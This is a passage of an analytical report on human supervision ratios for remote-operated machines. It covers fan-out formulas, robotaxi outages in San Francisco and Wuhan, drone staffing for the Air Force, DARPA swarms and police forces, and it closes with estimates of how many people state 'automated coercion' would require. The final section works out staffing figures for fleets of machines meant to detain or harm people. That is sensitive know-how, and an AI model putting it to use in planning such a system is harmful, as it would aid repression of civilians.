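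The ratio also makes the saving look larger than it is, because a restocking arm replaces only part of one job. Telexistence claimed in 2022 that each machine could save a shop one to three hours of work a day, according to a Bloomberg article republished by the South China Morning Post. Across 300 shops, that would be 300 to 900 hours a day. Sixty employees who each spend 34 hours a week at their desks supply about 290 hours a day. If all of them are needed to watch the arms, the system saves between almost none and two-thirds of the shops' restocking labour. Six desks staffed around the clock, each covering 50 robots, would need only 144 hours a day, and the system would save between half and five-sixths. Shops can save money even at the low end, because Astro Robotics pays its operators roughly $250 to $315 a month.

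## What limits the number of machines one person can look after?

An operator in Manila can look after dozens of shelf-stocking arms, while a person in a headset can run only one humanoid. Most of the difference comes from how long a machine works before it needs help and how long that help takes. These two times set the maximum number of machines per operator. Real operations stay below that maximum because operators lose time noticing problems and switching between machines, and because one event, such as a power cut, can leave hundreds of machines needing help at once.

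### Time alone and time with a person

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich worked out the limit on how many robots one person can look after, which they call "fan-out". When nobody is attending to a robot, its performance, such as its speed towards a goal, declines as its last instruction goes out of date. The time it takes to drop below an acceptable level is the neglect time (NT). A person then spends an interaction time (IT) getting the robot going again.

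Each robot therefore needs a person for IT minutes out of every NT + IT. The reciprocal of that fraction is the number of robots that would fill the person's time completely:

FO = (NT + IT) / IT = NT/IT + 1

If a machine runs alone for 20 minutes and then needs one minute of help, one operator can look after at most 21 machines. While the first machine runs, the operator can help 20 others for a minute each and return to the first just as it stops. A machine that a person steers continuously spends almost no time running alone, so the limit is one. The same calculation gave the limits of 25 and 50 cars for Cruise, whose cars had a remote help session open 2–4% of the time.

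Doubling the time a machine runs alone to 40 minutes, or halving the time a person spends helping it to 30 seconds, would raise the limit to 41. Engineers can't always change one without affecting the other. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that accepts instructions in formal logic. It might run for much longer by itself, but writing the instructions could take so long that its owner would gain nothing.

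Slowing a robot down also lengthens its neglect time, because the robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle. One person could then look after more robots without getting any more done. A company that reports more robots per person may have better software, slower machines or easier work.

### Racing robots through mazes

In 2004, Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* tested the idea by giving each participant 18 simulated robots and a maze with ten hidden targets. Groups of eight people raced for cash prizes, and the researchers counted how many robots each person kept moving on average. They tried three kinds of robot in mazes with more or fewer obstacles.

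| What the robot does at an obstacle | Robots kept moving, 35% obstacles | Robots kept moving, 22% obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.46 | 1.84 |
| Bounces off and tries to continue | 2.94 | 3.36 |
| Plans a way round whatever is nearby | 5.11 | 9.09 |

Better software more than tripled the number, and with the best robots an easier maze added nearly 80% more. A ratio from one place is therefore a poor guide to another, and differences between places may partly explain WeRide's much lower ratio in Saudi Arabia. A smaller display, which made participants scroll around the maze, reduced the best robots' figure from 5.11 to 3.97. With the simplest robots running at triple speed, the figure was 0.89, so people could not keep even one robot going all the time.

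The formula fitted most of these results, but only after the researchers changed how they measured the time a robot could be left alone. At first they let a robot run by itself and timed how long it took to get stuck. Those times were too long, because people redirected a robot early when they saw it heading for a dead end, and gave shorter journeys to robots they didn't trust. Simulated robots also never crash, so operators of real ones have more reason to step in early and would manage fewer.

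Interaction time varies too. A person has to choose which robot to help, understand its situation, plan what it should do, and enter the command. The first two steps take longer as the number of robots grows. Olsen and Goodrich suspect that understanding each new situation is the main limit on fan-out, however capable the robots are. In the maze experiments, the computed effort per robot rose slightly as people handled more robots.

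Each added machine therefore brings a smaller gain. Eventually the operator has no attention left and extra machines stand idle. Overall productivity can even fall, because the idle machines still distract the operator. Wickens, Gosakan and colleagues (2013), in *Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, searched the literature and built their model of operators around this pattern of diminishing gains and eventual loss.

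### The cost of waiting

The basic formula assumes that somebody attends to a machine the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, dropped that assumption. (Cummings is Missy Cummings, the critic of robotaxi companies' secrecy.) They added a waiting time, WT:

FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

If each machine runs alone for 20 minutes and then needs one minute of help, one person can look after at most 21 machines. An average wait of one minute lowers that limit to 11, and a four-minute wait lowers it to five.

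A machine may wait because the operator is busy with another one or hasn't noticed that anything is wrong. It also waits while the operator thinks, but Cummings and Mitchell count that as part of the interaction time. To measure each kind of delay, they had 12 people, most of them in military service or officer training, supervise four simulated drones on a mission to attack air defences. The drones flew preset routes, and the participants had to change the plan when targets or threats changed.

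Drones waited an average of 35 seconds in a queue, and 264 seconds when the operator had not noticed a problem. When Cummings and Mitchell included these waits in the formula, the predicted limit fell by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the computer helped. The 36% drop came with the most automated version, which armed and fired by itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. More help was not always better. Users of one version that pointed out upcoming busy periods and suggested schedule changes became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they neglected the drones.

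Only three people tried each version, so the percentages are rough. Every participant had four drones throughout, so the predictions for larger numbers of drones were not tested. The formula gives a deliberately cautious bound because it counts the time a machine waits in the queue as operator time, although the operator is helping another machine during those minutes.

Robotaxi companies avoid much of the longest delay in the experiment because their cars request help, so nobody has to spot the trouble on a screen. This works only if the software correctly identifies the kind of trouble, which Cruise's software failed to do in the 2023 collision.

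Cummings and Mitchell also cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Keeping the operator below that level would lower the limit from 21 to about 14 for the machines that run for 20 minutes and then need one minute of help.

### A fleet that copes on average

The corrected formula takes the waiting time as given. In practice, the wait depends on how many machines need help at the same moment, which is hard to tell from a monthly average.

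Suppose a fleet of 3,000 machines has 70 operators on duty, any of whom can answer any machine. If each machine makes one request an hour and each request takes one minute, the requests add up to 3,000 minutes of work an hour. That is enough to keep 50 operators busy, which leaves 20 spare. If machines get stuck independently, the number of requests in progress will usually stay within about seven of 50, and all 70 operators will hardly ever be busy at once.

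Then something happens that affects every machine, and each one now needs help three times for every hour it runs. Keeping all 3,000 running would mean answering 9,000 requests an hour, which would take 150 people. Seventy people can answer only 4,200, enough to keep 1,400 machines running. The other 1,600 are stopped, with 70 getting help and 1,530 waiting for it.

| | Ordinary hour | After requests triple |
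|---|---|---|
| Requests per running machine per hour | 1 | 3 |
| Operators needed to keep the whole fleet running | 50 | 150 |
| Operators on duty | 70 | 70 |
| Machines running | about 2,950 | 1,400 |
| Machines getting help | about 50 | 70 |
| Machines waiting | almost none | 1,530 |
| Average wait for a one-minute answer | almost none | about 22 minutes |

These figures assume that a stopped machine makes no new requests. That is reasonable for a car halted at a junction, since it can't reach the next one until somebody answers its first request. As machines stop, fewer are left to send requests, until the number arriving matches the 4,200 that operators can answer. If stopped machines led to more requests, for instance by blocking other machines, fewer than 1,400 would be running. The number running would be higher if some machines solved their own problems while they waited, as Waymo's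 cars often do.

At first, about 150 machines would stop each minute while operators restarted 70, so roughly 1,000 would be standing still within 20 minutes. Once the emergency ended and requests fell back to one an hour, the operators would still need about three-quarters of an hour to clear the queue.

None of this would be visible in the averages. If requests tripled for two hours in a 720-hour month, the monthly average would rise by about half a percent. The company could truthfully report 43 machines per operator, and operators who were busy about 70% of the time, for a month in which more than half its fleet came to a halt. The problem is correlated demand, meaning many machines needing help at the same time because of one cause. The invented fleet can absorb a 40% rise in requests from all its machines at once, but a larger rise would leave some machines stopped.

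### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where each driver stops and then takes a turn. They can do this without help, but they sometimes send a remote agent a request to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused "a concentrated spike" in requests. The resulting backlog delayed some answers, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

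The total work could have been small. If each of those 7,000 crossings had required a 30-second answer, that would have been 58 hours of work, which 70 agents, the number Waymo reported two months later, could finish in 50 minutes. The fire broke out in the afternoon, and Waymo kept its service running until the evening. So either the requests were heavily bunched, as Waymo's account implies, or each one took far longer than usual, or many cars sent requests at junctions they never crossed. All three could be true. A blackout shortens the time a car can run alone, and gridlock makes each scene harder for an agent to understand. If the time a car could run alone dropped from 60 minutes to 20 and each request took two minutes instead of one, the limit would fall from 61 cars per agent to 11.

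The city examined the consequences at a hearing on 2 March 2026. The county transport authority's (SFCTA) summary lists at least 63 cases in which somebody had to retrieve a Waymo car in person. City emergency workers removed at least two of those cars. At least three cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

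According to the same summary, more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled. That is hard to reconcile with the size of the local fleet. Jacobs, in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*, put it at more than 800 cars for the whole Bay Area, and Gioino (2026), in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*, put it at 800 to 1,000. The 1,500 may be a count of stoppages, with some cars stalling more than once.

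Other workers fell behind along with the remote agents. Waymo told the hearing that the surge had also delayed answers on its phone line for emergency workers, and city officials complained that one response had taken almost an hour. Tow-truck firms received a rush of requests too, according to Jalopnik's *Waymo's Driverless Robotaxis Still Need A Lot Of Human Assistance*, which draws on a Washington Post report. One operator told the Post that crews could spend ten minutes to an hour looking for a car because Waymo doesn't share its exact location. A car that nobody can help remotely has to wait for this slower help in person, which the ratio of cars to remote agents doesn't account for. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency department, told the hearing that her responders were becoming "a default roadside assistance" for the cars.

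### Bad software or bad management?

Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller outages. Its main remedy after the blackout was a software change that gave all its cars information about power cuts in their area, so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. It also promised better emergency planning and more training for emergency workers.

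Philip Koopman, the safety engineer, told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the episode an "operational management failure" because the company could not deal with so many cars needing help at once, and said it should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began.

The two accounts are compatible, and Koopman's explains more. The confirmation rule caused the requests, so changing it was sensible. But people at Waymo had also decided to keep an early precaution as the fleet grew, without enough agents to handle a citywide blackout, and to carry on taking passengers into the evening. A software update for power cuts also doesn't address other events that make many cars need help at once. Koopman's example was an earthquake, which could damage roads, signals and phone networks together.

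The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith considered other explanations in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* before Waymo published its own. He suggests that the cars might have lost their wireless connection or rejected every path the agents proposed. Requests might also have been sorted and assigned poorly, so that delays grew faster than the shortage of agents alone would explain. Waymo's account of a backlog counts against a complete loss of connection but leaves the sorting question open. Waymo told the March hearing that it had since created a system for deciding which problems to handle first.

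Supervisors at the hearing asked how long the cars had blocked traffic, how many remote operators Waymo had for its fleet, and when it would have more capacity. Waymo declined to answer any of these questions, though it had published its worldwide number of agents and cars two weeks earlier. Nobody outside the company can work out how many more agents would have been enough without knowing how long the delays lasted and how many requests came in each hour.

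### When the connection fails

Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, had a stoppage in Wuhan, China, on the evening of 31 March 2026 that looked similar from the street. A traffic police officer said at least 100 cars were affected, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. Cars stopped in the lanes of busy roads, including elevated ones, and some were hit from behind. Police reported no injuries, but some passengers stayed in their cars for nearly two hours because getting out into traffic was too dangerous.

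The cause was probably different in Wuhan, which had no blackout or other obvious event that would have put 100 cars in a difficult situation at once. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) reports that Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought a breakdown in communication between the cars and Baidu's central system was more likely than a fault in the driving software. A recorded message in one car gave a "network issue" as the cause. A July article from the Chinese news portal ifeng (凤凰网), *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), states outright that the cars lost contact with the cloud, which triggered their programmed response of stopping where they were.

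Baidu itself had still not disclosed the cause or its repairs by early September, according to *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), an article from the Chinese financial news site 金融科技日报. Loss of connection is therefore the best available explanation, but it is unconfirmed.

More staff would help with an overload of requests, but not with a lost connection. In San Francisco the requests reached Waymo and waited for a free agent, so extra agents would have shortened the wait. If Wuhan's cars were cut off, their requests never reached anybody, and more assistants would have made no difference. Records of requests would show which happened in Wuhan, because overload leaves a long list of requests answered late, while a lost connection leaves a gap.

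One failure can also lead to the other. Stranded passengers in Wuhan phoned for help. One pressed the emergency button several times, was cut off each time, and reached customer service only after more than 20 calls, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). Another told reporters that somebody answered his emergency call within seconds. More telephone staff might have got passengers out sooner, but they could not have restarted the cars. In at least one case the link seems to have worked or come back, because a passenger told Wang that his car left the main carriageway after the emergency system responded.

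After the stoppage, Wuhan had no service for four months, until Apollo Go returned to a few outer districts in August. Gioino, citing Bloomberg, reports that Beijing stopped issuing new permits for driverless vehicles nationwide a few weeks after the stoppage, which kept Baidu's competitors from expanding as well.

Remote staff cannot fix some problems, even with a working network. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that Waymo cars caught in holiday gridlock in the summer of 2026 ran out of charge and blocked traffic for hours. A remote agent can respond quickly to a car with a flat battery, but someone still has to go and move it.

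### What the remedies cost

A company can employ enough operators for its worst hour. In the invented fleet, that means 150 people working without pause, or about 215 if each should be busy no more than 70% of the time. On an ordinary day, fewer than a quarter of the 215 would have anything to do. At five employees per desk staffed around the clock, the extra 145 desks would need more than 700 employees.

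Staff on call are cheaper, but they need the same training as everyone else. They would arrive after the first thousand machines had stopped, but could still help clear the queue sooner. A company can also borrow agents from quieter cities, which works for a blackout in one city but not for a problem that affects all of them, such as a faulty software update. Waymo told the March hearing that it had strengthened its ability to bring in extra staff, according to Blasting News' *Waymo* (2026), but gave no numbers. Cummings wants the federal government to require companies to keep backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. She and Koopman also want to require additional permits once a fleet passes a certain size, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*.

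Fewer or shorter requests cost much less in wages. If the emergency raised requests in the invented fleet to two an hour per machine instead of three, the same 70 people could keep 2,100 machines running. If operators took 20 seconds over each answer instead of a minute, they could keep the whole fleet running even at three requests an hour. But both changes raise the risk of mistakes. Waymo's confirmation requests existed because a second opinion might prevent an accident, and removing one leaves the decision to the car alone. An agent who has only 20 seconds to answer may also make more mistakes, and an agent gave a wrong answer about the Austin school bus even when no backlog was reported.

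One answer could also serve many machines. A hundred cars may approach the same dark junction in an hour, and there is little point in checking the lights separately for each one. If the invented city had 300 dark junctions and an operator spent one minute checking each of them every ten minutes, the 1,800 checks an hour would take 30 people, however many cars passed through. Waymo's update does something similar by sending every car the same information about an outage. Smith makes a related point about jams. Some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others, so the right car has to move first, and an agent who treats each car as a separate problem may not know which one that is.

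The wrong answer in Austin misled one Waymo, but if a fleet reused an answer like that, it could mislead every car that arrived before somebody corrected it. A shared answer can also go out of date quickly, for example when a police officer begins directing traffic at a junction. Sharing is safest for facts that are the same for every car and easy to check, such as whether a district has power. Each car should rely on its own view to predict whether a pedestrian is about to step off the kerb.

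Koopman's remedy, suspending service early, may sacrifice the least. In the invented fleet, only 1,400 machines can run once requests have tripled, whatever the company does. If it parks the other 1,600 at the start, it loses hardly any service, and those machines wait at the kerb instead of in the middle of junctions. But the company has to decide quickly, on evidence that may turn out to be a false alarm, and at a time when passengers need transport more than usual because the trains have stopped. The cars must also reach a parking place, and some will need help on the way. Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over and then brought them back to its depots in waves.

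The remedies for a lost connection have to be in the car and the network. Cars can carry equipment for several mobile networks, but this costs more, and one power cut could still take down all of them. Cars can also move out of traffic without being told to. In June 2026 China completed a draft compulsory national standard which, according to ifeng's July article, requires a car to find a reasonable course of action by itself when communications are unstable or remote assistance fails. Smith has argued for years that SAE International should tighten its definition of a safe stop. He thinks a car that simply pauses in a live lane to wait for help, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at Level 3. A stricter rule would be hard to meet on an elevated road with no hard shoulder, because the car would have to drive to an exit without help.

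## How many people do military and police drones need?

The US Air Force's Reaper, a large armed drone, has two people at the controls whenever it flies, and the Air Force employs dozens of aircrew for each round-the-clock patrol. In a 2021 military exercise, one American operator directed 174 small robots at once, although 12 or 13 teammates helped keep them going. Some American police pilots can now fly up to four drones at a time, but they probably have fewer in the air for most of a shift.

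### Two seats to fill day and night

The best public figures on the Reaper drone come from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. According to GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2020), each crew has a pilot, who flies the aircraft, and a sensor operator, who runs its cameras. One crew at an overseas base handles take-off and landing, and another in the United States flies the rest of the mission over an electronic link. Most of the aircrew can therefore stay in the United States, but each flight needs at least two crews.

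The Air Force measures its patrols in "combat lines". One line is the capacity to keep a drone flying over a region for nearly 24 hours a day, including the trips to and from the target area. The Air Force flew 33 lines in 2008 and 60 in 2015. In August 2015, it had 908 active-duty pilots assigned to the Reaper and its predecessor, the Predator, or about 15 pilots per line.

That is three times the five or so people needed to keep one desk staffed around the clock. Separate launch crews, instructors and training time probably explain part of the difference. The full number of pilots per line was probably even higher, because Air National Guard crews also fly these drones and aren't counted in the 908.

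Even 15 pilots per line was too few for the Air Force, which had funding for 1,168 drone pilots that August. In an earlier report, GAO had found that pilots on temporary loan from crewed aircraft filled 37% of the drone pilot posts as of March 2016. Air Force headquarters staff said no other career field relied on loans that heavily.

By September 2019 the Air Force had 1,320 pilots and 919 sensor operators for its attack drones. If it was still flying 60 lines, it had 37 aircrew per line. Filling every funded post would have raised the number to 49.

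Fatigue was one reason for the growth. Drone units had been in continuous combat operations since 2007, with no set time away for training or leave. In 2017 the Air Force approved a policy of alternating combat with other duties, which required more crews and a new wing. A low number of people per patrol may mean only that the same people are working without a break. The training school was also short of instructors. The Air Force had calculated how many it needed from a 49-day course, but the course had grown to 83 days. The school didn't have enough instructors even by the old calculation, so it temporarily shortened the training.

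All these figures cover only pilots and sensor operators. Each line also needs mechanics, weapons crews and analysts to study the video, so its total must be well above 37. Software that let one crew fly four Reapers would reduce the number of aircrew, but people would still have to repair and arm four aircraft.

An "unmanned" aircraft can need more people than a crewed one because it can stay in the air after its crew gets tired. The A-10, a crewed attack jet, has to land before its only pilot is exhausted. A Reaper drone has two people at the controls, and they can hand over to the next shift while it keeps flying, so one aircraft can occupy several crews in a day. Before the Predator retired in 2018, the Air Force had more pilots for its two attack drones than for any category of crewed aircraft, according to *The Air Force Risks a Drone Pilot Shortage, GAO Finds* (2020). Taking the pilot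 out of an aircraft therefore needn't reduce the number of pilots. The extra staff make longer patrols possible, so the comparison doesn't show that drones are inefficient.

### A hundred robots in a mock town

A swarm, by contrast, depends on one person giving orders to many machines. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested this in a programme called OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics). For the last exercise, in November 2021, two teams of contractors brought their own robots and software to a mock town at Fort Campbell, an army base on the Kentucky-Tennessee border. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, measured how hard the commanders of one team worked. All three researchers belonged to that team, which the defence contractor Raytheon BBN led.

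The swarm consisted of small quadcopters and wheeled robots, often together with simulated vehicles that the commander directed in the same way. Printed tags around the town represented civilians, enemies, bombs and medics. The robots had to search the buildings, use what they found to locate an important target, and then secure it. The weapons were imaginary, so no commander had to decide whether to hurt anyone. A robot "neutralised" an enemy by exchanging a Bluetooth signal at close range, and an enemy could disable a robot in the same way.

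The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town and chose tactics such as surveying the outside of a building. Software could then pick suitable vehicles nearby, and each vehicle planned its own route. Adams compared the commander to an American football quarterback selecting a play, according to Oregon State University, where she works. She said that one person could not drive so many vehicles individually.

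Group commands raise fan-out, the number of machines one person can keep working, because the operator spends less time on each machine. If it takes a minute to send 20 drones to survey a district, that is only three seconds per drone. The operator no longer saves this time when each machine has to be chosen separately. One of the two commanders felt "red lined" during a shift that mixed real and simulated drones. The software would assign either kind, so the commander had to pick out only the simulated ones, knowing that launching a real one by mistake could endanger people nearby.

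### How often was the commander overloaded?

Software estimated the commander's workload every five seconds on a scale from 0 to 100. It used heart rate, breathing and posture from a chest strap, speech from a microphone, and the noise level in the room. A score of 60 or more counted as overload, and 25 or less as having too little to do. About every ten minutes, an experimenter also asked the commanders to rate their own workload, stress and fatigue.

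The commanders were overloaded in 377 of 12,181 usable estimates, which is about 3%, or half an hour out of 17 hours. By this measure, they never had too little to do.

Overload was much more common during difficult periods. On 16 November, visitors came to watch, and the team tried to keep as many vehicles moving as possible. The commander usually gave vehicles that blocked each other time to find a way round, but this time stepped in early. In the first 35 minutes, 16% of the estimates were in the overload range. The share fell below 5% once most of the visitors had left.

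The longest unbroken overload, four and a quarter minutes, came the next day while the radio network kept failing. Later in the same shift, drones began to fall, probably because of strong wind, while the commander's display was not updating and colleagues were asking for the remaining drones of that model to come back. A single cause had created work across much of the swarm at once, as the San Francisco blackout had created work for Waymo's remote agents. An average of 3% is of little use in judging whether one person could regularly cope with that.

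The 3% is also uncertain. The researchers could not fit an eye tracker inside the headset, so they used a standard value for visual workload, though directing a swarm depends heavily on sight. The noise meter malfunctioned in every shift, so they replaced the missing readings with random values from a plausible range. These gaps could hide some overload. But stress raises heart rate and breathing, which seems to have made the commanders' physical workload look higher than it was. The software that estimated workload was originally trained on data from people supervising a single simulated aircraft.

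Both commanders had worked on the system since 2017 and normally used it for several hours a week, so a newly trained soldier would probably find the job harder. About a sixth of the estimates came from a rainy day when the team stayed in a hotel conference room and commanded only simulated vehicles.

The count of "a hundred robots" also includes simulated ones. During the two-hour shift with visitors, the commander deployed 103 different vehicles, some real and some simulated. They were not all moving at once, because the scenario quickly put many out of action and the drones' batteries lasted only 10 to 20 minutes. The next day, a commander had more than 100 vehicles working at the same time, but all were simulated. Two commanders shared the shift with the most real vehicles, 140.

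The study is good evidence that an expert can direct a large search by giving orders to groups of machines, but much weaker evidence that one person could supervise 100 armed machines among real people, where a mistaken order could kill someone.

### Thirteen people behind one operator

Adams and colleagues describe how the commander also had help from team members who swapped batteries, watched for safety problems in the field, and ran the computer that passed orders to the vehicles. One person walked among the disabled drones with a Bluetooth device to "revive" them. During at least one shift, the team leader gave the commander instructions.

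The other team, from the defence company Northrop Grumman, published a headcount. Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023), in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, report that one operator controlled 174 real vehicles, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. The people on the team were:

| Role | People |
|---|---|
| Operator, who turned the plan into orders for the swarm | 1 |
| Commander, who decided what the swarm should do | 1 |
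| Health engineer, who monitored the network and fixed individual robots remotely | 1 |
| Field operations officer | 1 |
| Field support, who placed, recovered and maintained the vehicles | 8–9 |
| Network engineer from a supplier | 1 |
| Total | 13–14 |

That makes 12 or 13 vehicles per person. Even in the control room, the operator shared the work with the commander, who decided what to do next, and the health engineer, who dealt with faulty robots. Dividing the vehicles among those three people gives 58 each.

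The team also had an hour to prepare for each run, and no run lasted longer than three and a half hours. Filling the same 13 or 14 jobs day and night, with about five employees for each, would take 65 to 70 people, or one for every two or three vehicles. That estimate may be too high, since a permanent base would have better equipment than a field exercise. But the low-cost robots also broke down and needed regular maintenance. Northrop Grumman brought 274 of them and worked up to using 174 at once.

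The 174 vehicles had a fairly simple task, too. The team's ground robots could not locate themselves precisely enough to enter buildings, so the team mainly took part in the opening phase, spreading out and gathering information. Taranta and colleagues expected to need more kinds of order once the robots could navigate well enough to secure buildings. They also report that faulty hardware and insufficient automation sometimes left the operator with no useful order to give while robots stood idle.

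They expect the need for field support to shrink as the technology improves. A trailer at the exercise already did some of that work by storing and charging drones, moving them to the roof for take-off, and putting them away after landing. It had only two landing pads, so it suited a few drones on long watches better than a mass launch. A force that wanted a hundred drones in the air within minutes would need many such trailers, or people to set the drones out by hand.

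### One pilot at a time in Ukraine

Unlike the OFFSET swarms, small attack drones in Ukraine typically have one pilot each, who wears video goggles and steers the drone from launch to impact. At least one other person usually helps prepare the drone, its explosive and its antenna. A successful attack destroys the drone, so the crew has to prepare another for each attempt.

Some of these drones carry software that can lock on to a target the pilot has chosen and fly the last part of the way. The software is valuable because jamming often cuts the radio link near the target, but it hardly reduces the pilot's workload. If it flies the last 30 seconds of a ten-minute flight, the pilot is still busy for 95% of the time, and the fan-out formula gives a limit of 1.05 drones per pilot. Software that flew the whole route and needed the pilot only to confirm a target could raise the limit much further.

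Some attack drones already guide themselves over the last few hundred metres, but having one pilot generally control many of them is still mostly an ambition. A video of several drones flying together is weak evidence of such a shift because it doesn't show how many people launched them, watched their cameras or chose their targets. A unit that carried out the same number of attacks with fewer people over several months would be better evidence.

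### Four police drones per pilot

American police forces use drones mainly for observation. In a "drone as first responder" programme, a department keeps drones on rooftops or in charging docks and sends one to an emergency call, often before officers arrive. The pilot works from a control centre and doesn't have to drive to the scene.

For years, the main obstacle to using fewer people was a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) safety rule. It required somebody to keep the drone or the sky around it in view, so a department often needed a visual observer as well as a pilot. DroneXL (2026) traces the change to 2020, when police in Chula Vista, California, became the first force with a waiver for a limited kind of flight beyond the pilot's sight. More than 600 agencies later obtained similar approval.

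In October 2024 the FAA let police in Campbell, California, try first-responder drone flights without an observer, according to the police news site Police1. Radar, optical sensors and a receiver for other aircraft's position signals replaced the observer. Police Magazine's *California Agency Receives Permission for Citywide DFR Program* (2025) reports that police in Elk Grove, also in California, then received permission to replace observers with detection equipment across the whole city. Police in Fort Wayne, Indiana, got a waiver that let them use fewer people on each mission, and the approval took only five weeks, according to Government Technology.

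Removing the observer can halve the staff for a flight from two people to one. The next step is to share the pilot. In March 2026 the American manufacturer Skydio announced that one pilot could now operate up to four of its drones and that the feature was reaching police agencies, according to Skydio's *Scaling DFR* (2026). The same limit of four applies to other users with the right waiver, as Skydio's *The BVLOS Revolution Continues* explains. ("BVLOS" means "beyond visual line of sight".)

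A pilot may fly up to four drones at once, though the usual number is probably lower. Suppose a department receives three suitable calls an hour, at random times, and each keeps a drone in the air for 20 minutes. The department has one drone up on average, but about a quarter of the time it needs two or more. If each pilot can fly only one, it must have a second pilot ready. A pilot who can fly four could work alone more than 99% of the time. The department then needs at least one fewer pilot per shift, even though it still averages one drone per pilot.

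More drones also don't always mean more work done. Skydio suggests, for example, sending a second drone to a long-running incident, which doubles the number of drones per pilot while the number of incidents stays the same.

Staffing one desk around the clock takes about five employees, so a department would have more pilots on its payroll than drones in the air, even if all four drones were always flying. It would also need dispatchers, technicians, and officers on the ground to make arrests.

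Autonomy Global's *FAA Sharpens Drone Rules for First Responders* reports that the FAA already allows one pilot to fly several drones in some delivery and farming work but reviews police requests case by case. The difference makes sense because a delivery company can plan and check its routes in advance and a farm has few bystanders, while a police drone may have to fly to any street at short notice. The FAA's first concern is the safety of other aircraft and people on the ground, so it is reluctant to approve a waiver that increases the danger to bystanders, even if the police request it to protect officers.

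Private security firms may have a higher limit. The FAA has allowed Sunflower Labs, whose drones patrol properties, to fly six at a time per pilot, according to Design & Development Today's *Startup Granted FAA Waiver*. The company calculates that this limit allows for at least 18 installed systems per pilot, including docked drones, because each drone can fly for up to eight hours a day. That works if patrols are spread evenly over 24 hours. If a storm set off alarms at all 18 properties, 12 of them would have to wait or find another pilot.

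The table uses machines in operation at the same time where possible.

| System | Date | Machines per operator | Total support staff | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force Reaper | 2019 | 0.5, since each aircraft has two operators | About 37 aircrew per patrol if there were 60 patrols, plus mechanics and analysts | Steers the aircraft and its cameras |
| OFFSET swarm, Raytheon BBN team | November 2021 | About 100 in a shift, some of them simulated | Unknown | Chooses tactics, and sometimes individual vehicles |
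| OFFSET swarm, Northrop Grumman team | November 2021 | 174 | 13–14, including the operator | Turns a commander's plan into group orders |
| Small attack drones in Ukraine | 2025–2026 | Usually 1 | At least one helper per pilot is common | Steers, though software may fly the last stretch |
| Police drones without a visual observer | 2024–2025 | 1 | Unknown | Flies or directs one drone |
| Police drones from Skydio | March 2026 | Up to 4 allowed, probably fewer in practice | Unknown | Directs several flights |
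| Sunflower Labs security drones | Current waiver | Up to 6 allowed | Unknown | Oversees automated patrols |

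## How many people would automated coercion still need?

Automated coercion means using machines in place of enforcers to watch, detain, disperse or harm people. No state does this on a large scale yet, so any headcount is an estimate. Keeping 100,000 machines on duty around the clock would take about 78,000 people, assuming 20 machines per operator and one field worker for every two machines. Other assumptions give totals from 23,000 to 700,000. Once one operator can look after 20 machines, the total usually depends more on the number of people who charge, repair and recover the machines than on the number of operators.

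### Staffing the control room

The number of operators follows from three quantities:

Operators employed = machines on duty ÷ machines per operator × staff per round-the-clock post

The last of these is about five, as in the earlier examples, or 4.2 before leave, sickness and training. The rotas of companies that run driverless vehicles fit this figure. Remote staff at Aurora, the truck company, work 12-hour shifts, three in one week and four in the next, according to Interiano. That averages 42 hours a week, or four people per desk before holidays and lunch breaks. At May Mobility, a shift lasts seven and three-quarter hours but includes only six hours and 55 minutes of active work, according to the company's letter to Markey. Five such shifts a week would mean 4.9 people per desk, again before holidays.

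A ruler could make operators work longer hours. If each spent 60 hours a week at the desk, 2.8 people could staff a post around the clock, though the US Air Force found that drone crews who worked without a break eventually needed relief.

A force of 100,000 machines would be very large by today's standards. Waymo had roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026 and reportedly wants 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*).

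If each of the 100,000 machines needs its own operator, the state has to employ 500,000 operators. At three machines per operator, which Human Progress gives as China's earlier rule for robotaxis, it needs about 167,000. At 20, the ratio Pony.ai reported in 2025, it needs 25,000. At 43, the ratio implied by Waymo's figures for February 2026, it needs about 11,600. That last number is probably too low, because Waymo's 43 includes parked cars and the formula counts only machines on duty. The estimate of 23 moving cars per agent gives almost 22,000.

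### Depots, supervisors and target lists

Nobody has published the number of field workers that a fleet of police robots needs, so a range of 0.1 to 1.5 per machine on duty is an assumption. The low end might suit small drones that charge themselves in docks. The high end is the New York Times's figure for all of Cruise's operations staff. That figure probably included the remote assistants, so using it for field workers alone would count those assistants twice.

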